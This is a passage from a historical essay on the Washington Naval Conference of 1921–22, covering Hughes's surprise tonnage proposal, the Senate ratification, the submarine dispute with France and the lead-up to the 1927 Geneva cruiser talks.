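Harding still hoped to build some of the ships. On 12 October 1921 he dined with Henry Cabot Lodge, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who wrote in his diary that the president felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built". Harding also thought the conference should open with an offer that would satisfy the country and put the question directly to the other powers. Lodge did not believe "for a moment" that Japan or Britain would accept. If they refused, he wrote, the responsibility would be theirs.

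Eight days later Harding met Hughes and Edwin Denby, the new navy secretary. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., Denby's assistant and a son of the former president, recorded in his diary that Harding wanted a proposal that would convince the country of the administration's honesty. If a foreign government then refused it, Congress would be "behind the administration's plans". In private, Harding said, "We'll talk sweetly and patiently to them at first," and that if this failed he would swear at them and start the arms race. He said this to a friendly journalist, according to The National Interest, or to Hughes, according to an article by the historian Roger Dingman for the U.S. Naval Institute.

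Private papers like these can show whether an offer was sincere or made for display. They show that Harding had prepared for a refusal and meant to use it against his opponents in Congress, but not that he hoped for one. The prediction was Lodge's, not Harding's. If Harding had disliked the idea of a treaty, he would have had little reason to entrust the plan to Hughes, who worked hard to get one.

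### Drafting the plan

The admirals of the General Board, the navy's senior advisory body, wanted any agreement to let them finish the 1916 programme, and most foreign experts expected that it would. Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the British navy, had told ministers in December 1920 that even a well-meaning American government could hardly give up ships it had already begun. The fifteen unfinished ships would have displaced 618,000 tons. If the Americans had completed them all and kept the eighteen older ships that Hughes eventually let them keep, they would have had over 1.1 million tons, more than twice the tonnage he proposed.

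Navy officials first had to decide how to measure the size of a navy. According to the adviser who wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute, they rejected budgets because governments could disguise them and prices differed between countries, and numbers of men because wages and reserve systems differed too. They settled on tonnage, which seemed hardest to falsify. They also had to decide whether to apply a ratio to the existing fleets or to the fleets that the Americans and Japanese had planned, which would produce much larger navies.

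Hughes proposed to freeze the navies at their existing strength and to scrap old ships as well as new ones. He counted work already done on unfinished ships as part of existing strength, which helped the Americans because they had done much more of it than anyone else. The resulting ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan was 5:5:3, or 10:10:6. This left Japan with six-tenths of the American fleet, compared with nine-tenths in Buckley's estimate for 1928, even though the freeze favoured nobody on paper.

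According to the adviser, only the delegates, the technical naval committee and two clerks had seen the proposal. Rear Admiral William Pratt made the copies himself, Roosevelt carried them to Hughes by hand, and Hughes locked them in his safe. Roosevelt wrote that the intention was "to spring everything" on the opening day. British diplomacy relied heavily on reading other countries' telegrams, but Erik Goldstein notes in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer that there were no telegrams about the plan. Hughes did not trust his ambassador in London enough to tell him. On the eve of the conference Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister who led the British delegation, handed Hughes drafts of agreements on the Pacific and China. Hughes took them politely and hinted that he had something big to announce, but gave no details.

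The secrecy also helped at home. If the plan had leaked in October, the admirals and their supporters in the big-navy lobby would have had weeks to defend the threatened ships, and newspapers would have covered it as a quarrel inside the administration.

### The speech of 12 November

The organizers delayed the opening by a day so that it would follow the burial of an unknown American soldier at Arlington on 11 November, the anniversary of the armistice. Harding spoke first and, as expected, offered no plan. In his *Address Opening the Washington Conference* (1921), he reminded the delegates of the burial and told them that a hundred million Americans "frankly want less of armament and none of war". He mentioned the cost of armaments almost as often as the dead.

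Hughes began with a history of failed attempts at disarmament since the Hague conference of 1899. He argued that regulating naval competition was useless, because each building programme led to another, and that the only adequate way out was "to end it now". He added that no country could be expected to make the sacrifice alone. His four principles were that the powers should abandon all their capital-ship building programmes, scrap some older ships, respect the existing strength of each navy, and use capital-ship tonnage as the measure of a fleet, with smaller vessels in proportion. He also proposed that no power build a new capital ship for at least ten years.

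He then read out what each country should give up, class by class and often ship by ship, beginning with his own. The Americans had already spent over $330 million on their fifteen new ships, and some were more than 80 per cent complete. The figures below come from a 1921 U.S. Senate document that prints the speech and the full proposal, and from *The Washington Conference*, a report published in the British weekly The Spectator a week after the speech.

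| | New ships given up | Older ships scrapped | Tonnage given up | Ships kept | Tonnage kept | Later ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15, all begun | 15 | 845,740 | 18 | 500,650 | 500,000 |
| Britain | 4, none begun | 19 | 583,375 | 22 | just over 600,000 | 500,000 |
| Japan | 7, most of them begun | 10 | 448,928 | 10 | 299,700 | 300,000 |

Japan would also abandon eight ships that existed only as plans, which Hughes left out of the tonnage. The three totals add up to 1,878,043 tons, 45 per cent of it American. Britain would lose less than its total suggests. Old ships made up seven-tenths of the British tonnage, and Britain had already scrapped some of them. Work had not started on the four new ones, which were enlarged versions of the battlecruiser *Hood*. The Japanese ships included the *Mutsu*, a nearly finished battleship that the Japanese navy valued highly.

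The rest of the proposal attracted less attention. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The United States and Britain would each have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, 90,000 of submarines and 80,000 of aircraft carriers, and Japan three-fifths of each amount. Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because builders could easily adapt commercial ones, and left the limits for France and Italy to later discussion. He ended by promising that preparation for offensive naval war "will stop now".

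### The audience in the hall

Hughes spoke in Memorial Continental Hall, near the White House, before several hundred people. Nearly all members of Congress had places in the galleries, and they cheered. When Hughes tried to adjourn, they shouted for the foreign delegates to reply, and the leaders of the delegations did so one after another. The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose account Raza quotes, wrote that the congressmen behaved as if they were at a baseball game and called for the French premier, Aristide Briand, as they might have called for Babe Ruth. When a shocked British delegate told her that such things were not done, she replied that it had been done and would probably happen again.

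Nothing Raza cites from Roosevelt's diary or Hughes's papers suggests that anyone had planned the shouting, but the seating was planned. By cheering, congressmen publicly associated themselves with a plan that some of them would later have to vote on. The foreign delegates had to say something agreeable before they had consulted their experts or governments. Balfour and Admiral Katō, who led the Japanese delegation, offered only guarded courtesies, so the pressure produced no promises from them that day.

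Most of the newspapers Raza examined were enthusiastic. Democratic and Republican papers alike called the speech a bombshell, and many described it as peculiarly American diplomacy, blunt and businesslike. In the *Chicago Defender*, one of the leading Black newspapers, A. L. Jackson praised the plan because "the man in the street" could understand it. But *The Independent*, a monthly, complained that Hughes had scrapped obsolete battleships and ignored aircraft, and *The Toiler*, a communist weekly, called the speech an "attack of astounding kindness" on behalf of American imperialism. Raza's sample is weighted towards large East Coast papers, and it records the views of journalists, which may have differed from those of their readers.

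### Winning consent at home

Wilson had taken no senator to Paris in 1919, and the Senate had rejected his treaty. Harding avoided that mistake by appointing both parties' Senate leaders to the American delegation, alongside Hughes and Elihu Root, a former secretary of state. Lodge led the Republican majority and the Foreign Relations Committee, and Oscar Underwood led the Democratic minority. The two men who would have to win the Senate's approval for the treaties therefore helped to negotiate and sign them. Harding left out Borah, whose resolution had prompted the conference.

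The American delegates had a committee of twenty-one advisers, whom the administration presented as representatives of the public. Four were women, which astonished several foreign diplomats. All twenty-one were white, and ten were present or former officials or officers. The member who wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute complained that the delegation "relied only to a small extent" on the committee, and that he had learned so little from his duties that he had to work from public documents. The committee was more useful for dealing with public opinion. One of its subcommittees summarized the newspapers for the delegates, and in December Hughes read out a statement by the full committee to decline a British proposal on submarines, which let him present his refusal as the view of American citizens.

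Hughes also made an effort with reporters. After the conference a group of them gave him a pair of scissors, an allusion to the Gordian knot, and he replied with a public statement complimenting the press. He wrote that his hardest task had been to "maintain the proper contact" with public opinion without arousing suspicion or giving away secrets. The statement was a press release, so it is weak evidence of his feelings, but it describes his practice well. Only seven of the conference's 59 official sessions were open. His staff gave out reports on the others soon afterwards, and small groups of diplomats did much of the bargaining in private. Journalists who remembered Paris were still impressed. There, a limited number of them had watched the main sessions from the next room, mostly standing.

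According to Roosevelt's diary, Hughes had said that opening with a public plan was the only workable way to win the American people's support for the administration. But the publicity was hard to control. After the second open session, Roosevelt was disturbed to find reporters reading meanings into the British and Japanese speeches that he knew were not there.

### The British delegation

The British expected very little from the Washington conference. Sir Eyre Crowe, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had doubted whether the Americans had "thought out any proposal at all". Lloyd George predicted that the newspapers would cover the conference heavily for a week and then lose interest. He stayed at home, partly because of negotiations over Ireland and partly, Goldstein suggests, because he did not want his name on a failure. His foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, had proposed adding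 a member of the opposition to the delegation for the same reason. Balfour sailed on 2 November without written instructions. He read the available papers between bouts of seasickness, and after landing he cabled London with what he supposed his instructions were.

Before anyone had made an offer, the Naval Staff in London had shrewdly advised the British delegation to leave the initiative entirely to the Americans, so that world opinion would not turn on Britain if the talks failed, and then to guide the discussion into suitable channels. The staff had not imagined an offer so detailed that it would leave little room for such guidance. They opposed a building holiday and had technical objections to measuring fleets by tonnage, and Hughes had just proposed both to a cheering hall.

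Roosevelt watched the British delegation as Hughes spoke. Lord Lee, the civilian head of the navy, "turned the several colors of the rainbow" and threw notes to Beatty, who stared at the ceiling. Another admiral, Ernle Chatfield, went red and then white. Balfour gave no sign of what he thought. Roosevelt was obviously enjoying himself and may have exaggerated, but his description agrees with what is known of the delegation's preparations.

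In London, the most influential people welcomed the plan. Winston Churchill, then colonial secretary, told the American ambassador that his hat was off and "as high as he could throw it". *The Spectator* praised the offer's "noble sincerity" and looked forward to immense relief for the taxpayer, though its editors cared even more about friendship between Britain and America. Beatty hurried home to argue against the building holiday, fearing that the shipyards would lose the capacity to build large warships and that Britain's fleet would fall behind in quality. John Maurer, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, finds that the cabinet intended to accept whether or not the Admiralty agreed. Britain did eventually build two new battleships, but Maurer attributes this mainly to the Japanese, whose insistence on keeping the *Mutsu* let the other powers claim something in return.

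### What publicity added

There are good reasons to think that Hughes would have obtained a treaty of some kind even if he had sent the same figures to London and Tokyo privately. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, written for the think tank NIPP, argues that governments generally use such agreements to endorse decisions they have already made at home. The British case gives him some support. The Naval Staff had already accepted equality with the United States and had asked for a margin of three to two over Japan, close to the five to three that Hughes proposed. The cabinet wanted to spend less, and it could now give up four ships that Britain had not begun building in return for the United States giving up fifteen.

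Maurer thinks this makes the outcome look too easy. Lloyd George sought a naval agreement with Wilson at Paris in 1919 and sent Lord Grey to Washington later that year to try again, but both attempts failed. When governments agreed to meet in 1921, most of those involved expected a treaty that would leave room for new ships. Britain by itself was considering eight to twelve. Maurer compares such a treaty with the Soviet-American agreements of the 1970s, which let both sides add many weapons. The cost of building explains why all three governments came to Washington, but they could also have saved money by building more slowly.

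Hughes's willingness to offer sacrifices first probably did more than the publicity to make the deep cuts acceptable abroad. The two effects are hard to separate, because the offer could impress people only once they heard about it, and they heard about it before any admiral could object. The British and Japanese navies each obtained changes to the plan, so Ernest May overstates the case when he writes, in a foreword to the same collection, that its "instant popularity" left the admirals powerless. But the navies had to request exceptions to a plan that people already admired, which put them in a weaker position than arguing over a draft would have.

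American officials had broken Japanese codes and could read Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation. Dingman writes that these confirmed newspaper reports of what Japan would need in exchange for accepting 60 per cent. Hughes thus knew he could hold out for his ratio, but the telegrams could not help him with the Senate or taxpayers, and he could hardly have told either about them.

Comparing the proposal with the treaty of February 1922 gives a rough test of whether publishing the figures constrained the negotiators. The ratio for the three largest navies did not change, and their ceilings for capital ships rose by 5 per cent. The allowance for aircraft carriers, which few newspaper readers had noticed, rose by 69 per cent. The treaty dropped the totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The best-known numbers therefore changed least, which fits Schelling's argument about public commitments.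 But there are other explanations for the larger changes, since the Americans wanted to turn two unfinished battlecruisers into carriers and France refused to accept limits on smaller vessels. Roosevelt's diary gives more direct evidence. He recorded that the Americans rejected a British request to change how tonnage was calculated because of how the public would see it.

Publicity also weakened Hughes's bargaining position. The adviser who wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute observed that Hughes had announced a complete plan "with no negotiable points in reservation". The Republicans needed a success to set against Wilson's failure with the League, so Hughes had to get a treaty, and he had to make new concessions to win the other side's consent. The largest was a promise to build no further fortifications on American islands in the western Pacific, which Japan wanted in return for accepting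 the ratio. In the terms of bargaining theory, Hughes had tied his hands on the size of the fleets, but he had also committed himself to reaching an agreement, which gave Japan leverage. He may have thought the fortification promise a small concession because, according to The National Interest, he believed Congress would never have paid for major bases on Guam and in the Philippines anyway.

A quick agreement was worth some concessions because navies were reluctant to scrap ships that were nearly complete, as the argument over the *Mutsu* showed. Maurer estimates that after another year's work, five more American battleships and two battlecruisers would have been over half finished, and three other battleships would have been close to joining the fleet.

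### The Senate in 1922

Harding laid the treaties before the Senate on 10 February 1922, and in his *Address to the Senate Laying Before it a Group of Treaties* he said he had brought the complete minutes. The Foreign Relations Committee approved the naval treaty unanimously after a few hours, without holding hearings, so naval officers who disliked it never testified. Lodge told the Senate that naval advisers, like the experts who give evidence on a tariff bill, supplied technical knowledge, while the president and Congress made the decisions. The Senate approved the treaty after a few days of debate, with one senator voting against. A separate treaty on trade with China passed by 66 votes to none, according to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 295* (1922).

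The exception was the Four-Power Treaty, which replaced the Anglo-Japanese alliance with a promise by Britain, Japan, France and the United States to consult one another about disputes in the Pacific. It had not been on the agenda, a few delegates had negotiated it privately, and the public learned of it only when it was finished. Borah and Senator Hiram Johnson suspected that it contained a hidden alliance. Harding reluctantly accepted a reservation denying this, and the Senate consented by 67 votes to 27. If five supporters had changed sides, the treaty would have fallen short of two-thirds. Lodge had used the popularity of the naval treaty to help it pass, by scheduling the Four-Power vote first and making it plain that the naval treaty depended on the result.

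Within a few days, the same senators gave almost unanimous consent to a treaty that had begun in public and nearly refused one that had begun in secret. The treaties' terms probably explain the difference better than openness does. Senators who had fought the League would have distrusted any promise to consult with three foreign powers, even one negotiated in public, whereas scrapping battleships committed the country only to spending less.

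### Party advantage and public pressure

In *Power in the Pacific* (1976) Dingman argued that domestic politics was the main reason the Americans shaped their proposal as they did. His later article for the U.S. Naval Institute says that all three governments went to Washington seeking political advantage at home, and that this was plainest in Harding's case. Harding had won a huge majority, but many people thought him a lightweight, his party was still quarrelling over the League, and Borah was taking foreign policy out of his hands. By Dingman's account Harding resisted, wavered and gave in, then tried to recover his authority by choosing the delegates himself and demanding a plan "sufficiently drastic" to impress the country. The conference also let civilians settle a contest with the navy, since diplomats ran the negotiations and admirals only gave technical advice.

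The older view, which The National Interest still takes in part, is that public feeling forced Harding to act. This conflicts less with Dingman's account than it seems to. Dingman's account also depends on public pressure, since taking up disarmament could strengthen Harding against Borah only because disarmament was popular. But Dingman also explains the form of Harding's response. Borah had asked for a meeting and a substantial reduction, but not for a surprise speech, a list of ships or a delegation led by Hughes and Lodge.

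The dates and votes suggest that the conference was held in 1921 because of public pressure. Harding's allies were still fighting Borah's amendment in late May, and the invitations went out only after both houses had passed it. The private papers support Dingman's account of the proposal. They show the president and his advisers choosing terms in October for their effect on voters and Congress, and planning how to benefit from a refusal. Borah, the churches and newspaper editors began the publicity by campaigning for a conference, and officials staged its opening.

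The size of the American offer does not show whether Harding was following public opinion or trying to mobilize it. He gave up the six battlecruisers he had hoped to build, and Hughes proposed to abandon every capital ship under construction, though Borah had originally asked for half. This could mean that public demand for deeper cuts pushed Harding further than he wanted to go. But a president trying to mobilize opinion would also have made a drastic offer, because it was the best way to impress the country and shame any government that refused.

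Maurer compares Harding's plan with President Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. In both cases, a refusal would have strengthened the case for building. Harding intended to go back to Congress after a refusal for the money to finish his ships. Buckley doubts that Congress would have paid, whatever Britain and Japan had done. Both countries accepted the main terms, so Harding never had to ask.

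## The submarine dispute and the pressure on France, 1921–22

In December 1921, with the capital-ship ratio almost settled, the British delegation made its own appeal to American opinion. On the 22nd Lord Lee asked the five naval powers to abolish the submarine. As the British had expected, none of the other four governments supported him. Raza explains that the British worded the proposal in humanitarian terms because they hoped the American public would take it up. Many people in Britain also wanted abolition, though ministers and officers disagreed about it.

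### The British appeal

German submarines had nearly forced Britain out of the war by attacking merchant ships, and Americans remembered the civilians and neutral sailors who had drowned. Carrie Chapman Catt, the founder of the League of Women Voters, called the submarine "Hell born; satanic, diabolic, infernal". Lee drew on the same memories. He argued, according to Douglas in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, that the submarine's real value lay in destroying commerce, which meant murder and piracy. Lee offered to scrap the whole British submarine fleet of 80,000 tons, the largest in the world, if the other powers would scrap theirs.

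Britain depended on seaborne trade, so it stood to gain more than any other country from abolishing submarines. Captain H. H. Bemis of the American navy's submarine section had written in November that Britain would naturally be glad to outlaw a weapon that challenged its supremacy. In a dispatch to Balfour that stayed secret until 1930, Churchill praised the appeal but saw very little chance of success. If it failed, he wrote, the delegation must insist "at all costs" on freedom to build any number of ships under about 10,000 tons, including cruisers. Ministers may have sincerely wanted abolition, but a refusal would also give them a reason to keep building cruisers.

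Lee told Theodore Roosevelt Jr. beforehand that the British would not leave the conference if they lost, and he repeated in committee that they would not endanger the capital-ship agreement. The next day Balfour admitted he had no hope of important support from the other delegations, but he trusted that the debate would reach people outside the room.

The British wanted an open session to reach them, and the newspaper cable *France Accepts Ratio* reported that they were pressing for one that week. Hughes, who had opened the conference before cheering galleries, kept this debate in committee. Birn (1970), in *Open Diplomacy at the Washington Conference of 1921–2*, cites a letter to Lloyd George in which Sir Maurice Hankey of the British delegation wrote that Hughes had intervened because an open session might call into question the "moral position of the United States". Reporters still received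 the transcripts, but Lee and Balfour had no crowd to put pressure on the other delegates.

### The American reply

At the Paris peace conference, American delegates had favoured abolishing submarines. Since then, naval planners had come to regard Japan as the most likely enemy and wanted submarines to defend American islands in the Pacific. Captain F. H. Schofield drafted a proposal for abolition in August 1921, but his colleagues gave it little attention. By December Hughes and Roosevelt privately agreed that abolition was a "foolish thing".

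Hughes avoided saying so in public and instead read out a report by the advisory committee that was supposed to represent American citizens. The advisers held that the submarine was a legitimate warship and a useful scout, that the United States would never wage unlimited submarine warfare, and that it needed a large submarine force to protect its distant possessions. theleansubmariner's *1921* (2022), a blog post on naval history, reproduces a complaint from the *Washington Times*, a Hearst newspaper, that Hughes had read the report "guardedly" and had carefully attributed it to the committee and not to the government. His caution spared him from personally offending Americans who hated submarines.

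The advisers had little claim to speak for the public on submarines. On 24 December the journalist Constance Drexel revealed in the Philadelphia *Public Ledger* that they had voted on their report before they began to collect opinions. Raza confirmed this from the committee's bulletins, which show that it adopted the report on 1 December and had received no letters about submarines before then. Douglas notes that the report closely resembled memoranda from the navy's General Board.

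Catt and Frederick Libby's National Council, the leading disarmament organization, urged people to write to the committee. In the thirteen days after 15 December, the committee received 365,203 letters for abolishing submarines or for total disarmament, and 23,305 for keeping submarines. Libby argued that the advisers no longer represented public opinion. But about half a million other letters asked the committee to leave the matter to the delegates, as the *Chicago Tribune* had recommended. The clerks counted a letter twice if it made two requests, and organized campaigns had prompted much of the mail, so the totals are a poor measure of what Americans thought. Still, they show that many people supported letting Hughes use his own judgment.

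Newspapers also disagreed. The *New York Herald* campaigned to abolish submarines, while Hearst demanded enough of them to stop any invasion and the *Washington Post* warned that abolition would strengthen the British navy at the expense of others. Scrapping battleships had pleased both pacifists and taxpayers, but people who hated submarine warfare had to choose between banning submarines and banning only their misuse. Hughes offered them the second, milder option.

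Elihu Root, another American delegate, proposed the rules on 28 December. They required submarines to obey the existing law on stopping and searching merchant ships, forbade their use as commerce destroyers, and made violations punishable as piracy. When other delegates suggested sending the rules to a panel of jurists, Root refused to let "a committee of lawyers" bury them and invoked the "voice of humanity". He later told the chairman of the General Board that he had designed the rules to "meet public opinion" about German lawlessness. Admiral Pratt thought they would not work and compared them to Prohibition. The conference adopted them as a separate treaty, but France never ratified it and it never took effect.

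### Hughes's telegram to Briand

Hughes had also put pressure on France over capital ships. He had excluded the French from the talks on the main ratio, and on 5 December their ambassador, Jules Jusserand, asked to join. According to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921), Hughes replied that the three countries able to continue a naval building race had to agree first. He hinted at news that would please France, probably its inclusion in the Four-Power Treaty.

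On 15 December he offered France 175,000 tons of capital ships, the same as Italy. The French delegates claimed the right to build ten new battleships of 35,000 tons each, or 350,000 tons. They had orders to seek equality with Japan, and they argued that France had the second-largest empire and had been unable to build during the war. They also feared that the conference would apply the same low ratio to smaller ships. Joel Blatt, in his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, finds that even Briand, who had gone home in November, thought the claim "excessive". The claim caused what The Spectator called a "storm of criticism".

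Hughes bypassed the French delegates and telegraphed Briand on 16 December. He wrote that the three largest navies had agreed, that Italy was willing, and that the whole plan now depended on France. He argued that France would gain because the larger navies were shrinking, and that it should spend its money on reconstruction instead of battleships. Blatt reads the last point as a hint of financial reprisals, since the United States was France's largest creditor.

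Briand replied on 18 December that he would accept the capital-ship figure, provided the ratio did not extend to cruisers, destroyers or submarines. He warned that parliament would turn his government out if he gave way on those. The conference released both messages on 20 December, and *A Frank Statement* summarised them for newspaper readers in New Zealand.

Hughes therefore made his demand privately and published it after he had won. But the French claim was already public, and Briand could see that people would blame him if the plan collapsed. Fear of blame probably hastened his answer, but he was not giving up much. The French navy had decided more than a year earlier to postpone large ships and concentrate on lighter ones, and it already had a quarter more battleship strength than Italy. Gabriel Guist'hau, the navy minister, said on 26 December that he would not spend "one centime"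 building the capital ships that France had just won the right to keep. The greater harm was to French pride, because the plan made France and Italy formally equal.

### The French refusal

Hughes ended the debate on abolition on 24 December and proposed smaller submarine fleets instead. The table gives the successive offers, using figures from Douglas and from *Great Powers Submarine Tonnage*, UK Parliament's record of a minister's answer in the House of Commons.

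| Proposal | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American plan, with France and Italy added later | 90,000 | 90,000 | 54,000 | 31,500 | 31,500 |
| British counter-proposal, mid-November | 45,000 | 45,000 | 27,000 | – | – |
| Hughes's compromise, 24 December | 60,000 | 60,000 | 31,452 | 31,391 | 21,000 |

Under the compromise, France, Italy and Japan would keep the tonnage they already had. The British accepted at once. The Japanese held out for 54,000 tons, the Italians insisted on equality with France, and Admiral Ferdinand de Bon, the chief French naval expert, said France needed 90,000.

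French ministers and officers discussed the demand at the national defence council on 26 December. The navy wanted submarines and light surface ships to protect the transport of troops from North Africa in a war with Italy or Germany. It had chosen totals higher than Italy could afford to match. Paul Doumer, the finance minister, asked whether the navy really meant to build so many ships, and Briand pressed the same question. Guist'hau called the figures indispensable. Briand regretted not having known earlier how little the navy cared about capital ships, because he could have traded them for concessions on lighter vessels.

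The French government ordered its delegates not to yield, and on 28 December they announced minimums of 90,000 tons of submarines and 330,000 tons of other light ships. Douglas gives 350,000 tons for the light ships, but Blatt takes the lower figure from the government's instructions. Balfour called the demand a "somewhat singular contribution" to a conference on reducing armaments. He had earlier asked against whom France was building the submarines. Albert Sarraut, who led the French delegation after Briand and his deputy had left, asked against whom Britain and the United States meant to use their 525,000 tons of battleships.

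Briand could refuse more safely on 28 December than on the 18th. A refusal on the 18th might have wrecked the conference, but he had since accepted the capital-ship figure, and Lee had promised not to endanger that agreement over submarines. An American spokesman had also told reporters that smaller ships mattered less than capital ships, according to the Evening Post's *Naval Limitation* (1921). France still risked bad press and some resentment over its war debts, which worried Briand, but it would not be responsible for the failure of the whole conference.

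The other powers also had no agreed submarine figure to hold France to. The three largest navies had settled their capital ship ratio before Hughes telegraphed Briand, so France looked like the only obstacle on that issue. On submarines, the British wanted none, the Americans wanted a large force governed by rules, and the Japanese also rejected the compromise.

Briand's warning about parliament was also credible. President Alexandre Millerand, the navy committee of the Chamber of Deputies and a colonial lobby had all become restive over concessions, and Guist'hau told Briand that any more would be "impossible". French opinion was divided. In 1920 members of the Chamber's finance committee had questioned the need for a large navy and urged talks with Italy. But the deputies who wanted to save money had already got their way on battleships, so they had less reason to fight the navy over submarines.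 Briand could get a low limit on capital ships accepted at home, but probably not one on submarines. He did not need the votes of American peace campaigners, so they could do little to change this.

### Who got the blame

American newspapers blamed France almost at once. Louis Seibold wrote in the *New York Herald* that the French had "torpedoed" the plan for naval limitation, and the *Washington Post* condemned their "course of folly". *The Independent* said the war had left the French with a "neurotic cynicism". Only a few journalists, mostly at the *New York Times*, explained that Briand was weak in parliament and that a harder nationalist would probably replace him if he conceded. Raza observes that reporters were far less curious about why the American delegation had opposed abolishing submarines or why Hughes had kept the debate private.

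The British escaped most of the blame for the lack of limits on cruisers and destroyers, though they had sought freedom to build cruisers since November. On the evening of 27 December, before the French gave their final answer, Balfour wrote to Hughes that Britain could not accept limits on anti-submarine vessels even if there were fewer submarines. That term could cover almost anything smaller than a battleship. The French demand of the 28th gave the British a better public justification for a position they had already taken.

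Some Americans suspected that foreign governments were manipulating the newspapers. E. B. Johns, the Washington correspondent of the *Army and Navy Journal*, complained that foreign delegations held press conferences every day and sent reporters huge amounts of mail, while Hughes gave them only dry facts. He thought that British and Japanese propaganda had persuaded the newspapers that France wanted to wreck the conference. Johns had some grounds for this suspicion, since Blatt also describes a persistent British campaign against the French. He had weaker grounds for his insinuations about who was paying the peace organizations. In February the *Army and Navy Journal* conceded that reporters might have turned to talkative foreigners because they had a story to write every day and American officials told them little.

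Hearst went much further, claiming in a signed front-page editorial on 27 December that British bankers owned the American delegates and that Balfour dictated their proposals the night before each session. He praised the French as the only delegates who were not "marionettes". His *New York American* also ran an article describing the campaign to abolish submarines as a British plot to convert them for mining the seabed. Its author was a convicted murderer and forger who wrote under a false name. Ida Tarbell, who despised such stories, thought that secrecy over submarines had helped them spread. Hughes had led the public in November to expect open diplomacy, but in December he held the one debate that might have embarrassed him in private.

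On 30 December Lee used German submarine warfare against the French by quoting an article from a French naval review. In it, Captain Raoul Castex appeared to justify the German campaign and to welcome a weapon that could destroy British naval power. De Bon called the article a "monstrosity" and disowned it on behalf of the navy. Jusserand later read out other passages to show that Castex had been explaining German reasoning and had condemned German methods. By then the accusation had contributed to one of the angriest meetings of the conference.

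### The reaction in France

Criticism from abroad caused a backlash in France, a form of what Putnam calls reverberation, and made concessions harder for French politicians to defend. The French already resented their exclusion from the early talks and their seats at the opening session, where the organizers had at first placed them among the British dominions. The Spectator reported Sarraut's complaint that the other powers had fixed French tonnage "without taking any account of her manifest needs". Pierre Marsac, a correspondent for *Le Petit Parisien*, told readers of the *Washington Post* that they had failed to notice how the conference was affecting opinion in France.

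French nationalists treated even the capital-ship figure as a humiliation. Raymond Poincaré, a former president, wrote that Briand had come home from Washington, opened his valise and shown that it was empty. Briand's government fell in January 1922, partly because of the conference, and Poincaré succeeded him. The royalist Charles Maurras later called the conference a second Trafalgar. These attacks exaggerated the damage, and the French navy privately thought that France had not made grave sacrifices.

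Blatt suggests that Britain and the United States could have offered France something in return for limits on submarines and light ships. Both had promised in 1919 to help defend France against Germany, but the promise had lapsed. A joint guarantee would have given French politicians a difficult choice, because it would have addressed the danger they feared most. Lloyd George discussed such an exchange with Briand and then with Poincaré, but he offered relatively little, and the Americans made no such offer.

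Poincaré criticized the naval treaty but slowly steered it through parliament. He attached a reservation that the ratio for capital ships and aircraft carriers did not reflect each country's maritime interests and could not apply to other vessels. Both chambers approved the treaty by large majorities in July 1923. Between 1924 and 1934 France added about 350,000 tons of warships, concentrating on the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that Briand had refused to limit.

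## The failure at Geneva in 1927

The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, and the three largest navies soon began building the biggest kind it allowed, ships of 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns. By 1926 Britain had eleven under construction, Japan six and the United States two. On 10 February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference at Geneva on the smaller classes of warship.

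### Why Coolidge called the conference

Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, traces the invitation largely to a dispute with Congress over money. Coolidge had left three of the eight cruisers authorized in 1924 out of his budget, arguing that it would be wrong to build them while the League of Nations was discussing disarmament. Congress restored the money, and early in 1927 its big-navy members tried to authorize ten more cruisers. Coolidge wanted a conference partly to hold off Congress, whereas in 1921 Congress had pushed a reluctant president into one. He could still say he was doing what Congress had asked, since the House had attached a request for a new conference to every naval building bill since 1922.

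France and Italy refused to take part and sent only observers, which left Britain, the United States and Japan. According to Fanning, these three exchanged messages between March and June about little except the names of their delegates. Frank Kellogg, the American secretary of state, told his ambassador in London that he expected no great differences with Britain. He had some reason to think so, since Admiral Hilary Jones had visited London in 1926 and reported that Admiral Beatty "unequivocally agreed" to extend the Washington ratios to all classes of ship, with a reservation only about Japan's share of cruisers. Britain's formal reply to the invitation should have worried Kellogg more, because it stressed the empire's long sea routes and its need to protect its food supplies.

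The British had a tactical reason for saying so little. Beatty opposed preliminary talks because the Americans had "scored tremendously" in 1921 by keeping their plan secret until the first public session. He expected less credit this time but wanted Britain to get it. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the two leading British delegates, soon decided that the secrecy had been a mistake, because the Americans had arrived suspicious. Beatty had copied Hughes's method but had no similar sacrifice to offer, since Britain led in cruisers and meant to keep its lead.

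Coolidge asked Hughes to lead the American delegation again, but Hughes saw little chance of success and declined. Kellogg also declined, partly because he thought a grand delegation would make the Americans look "overanxious". Coolidge settled on Hugh Gibson, the ambassador to Belgium, and Admiral Jones. Britain sent Cecil and William Bridgeman, the civilian head of the British navy.

### The cruiser quarrel in numbers

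The table sets the fleets of 1926, as Hall gives them, beside what each delegation had asked for by early July 1927.

| | Cruisers built and building | Their tonnage | New 10,000-ton ships building or planned | Request at Geneva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 63 | 380,670 | 13 | 70 cruisers, 15 of them heavy |
| United States | 40 | 334,560 | 8 | No more than 400,000 tons, with 25 heavy cruisers |
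| Japan | 43 | 289,701 | 10 | Limits near existing strength and current programmes |

The Admiralty reached seventy by counting five cruisers for every three battleships, or 25 for a fleet of fifteen, and adding 45 to guard trade routes. Admiral Jellicoe, a member of the delegation who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, told the conference that twelve of the 45 would be refuelling or under repair at any moment, leaving 33 to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or about one ship for every 2,500 miles. Fanning remarks that this argument undercut the Admiralty's case, because cruisers spread so thinly could not have stopped raiders anyway. Hall adds that the navy had needed destroyers, not cruisers, against wartime submarines.

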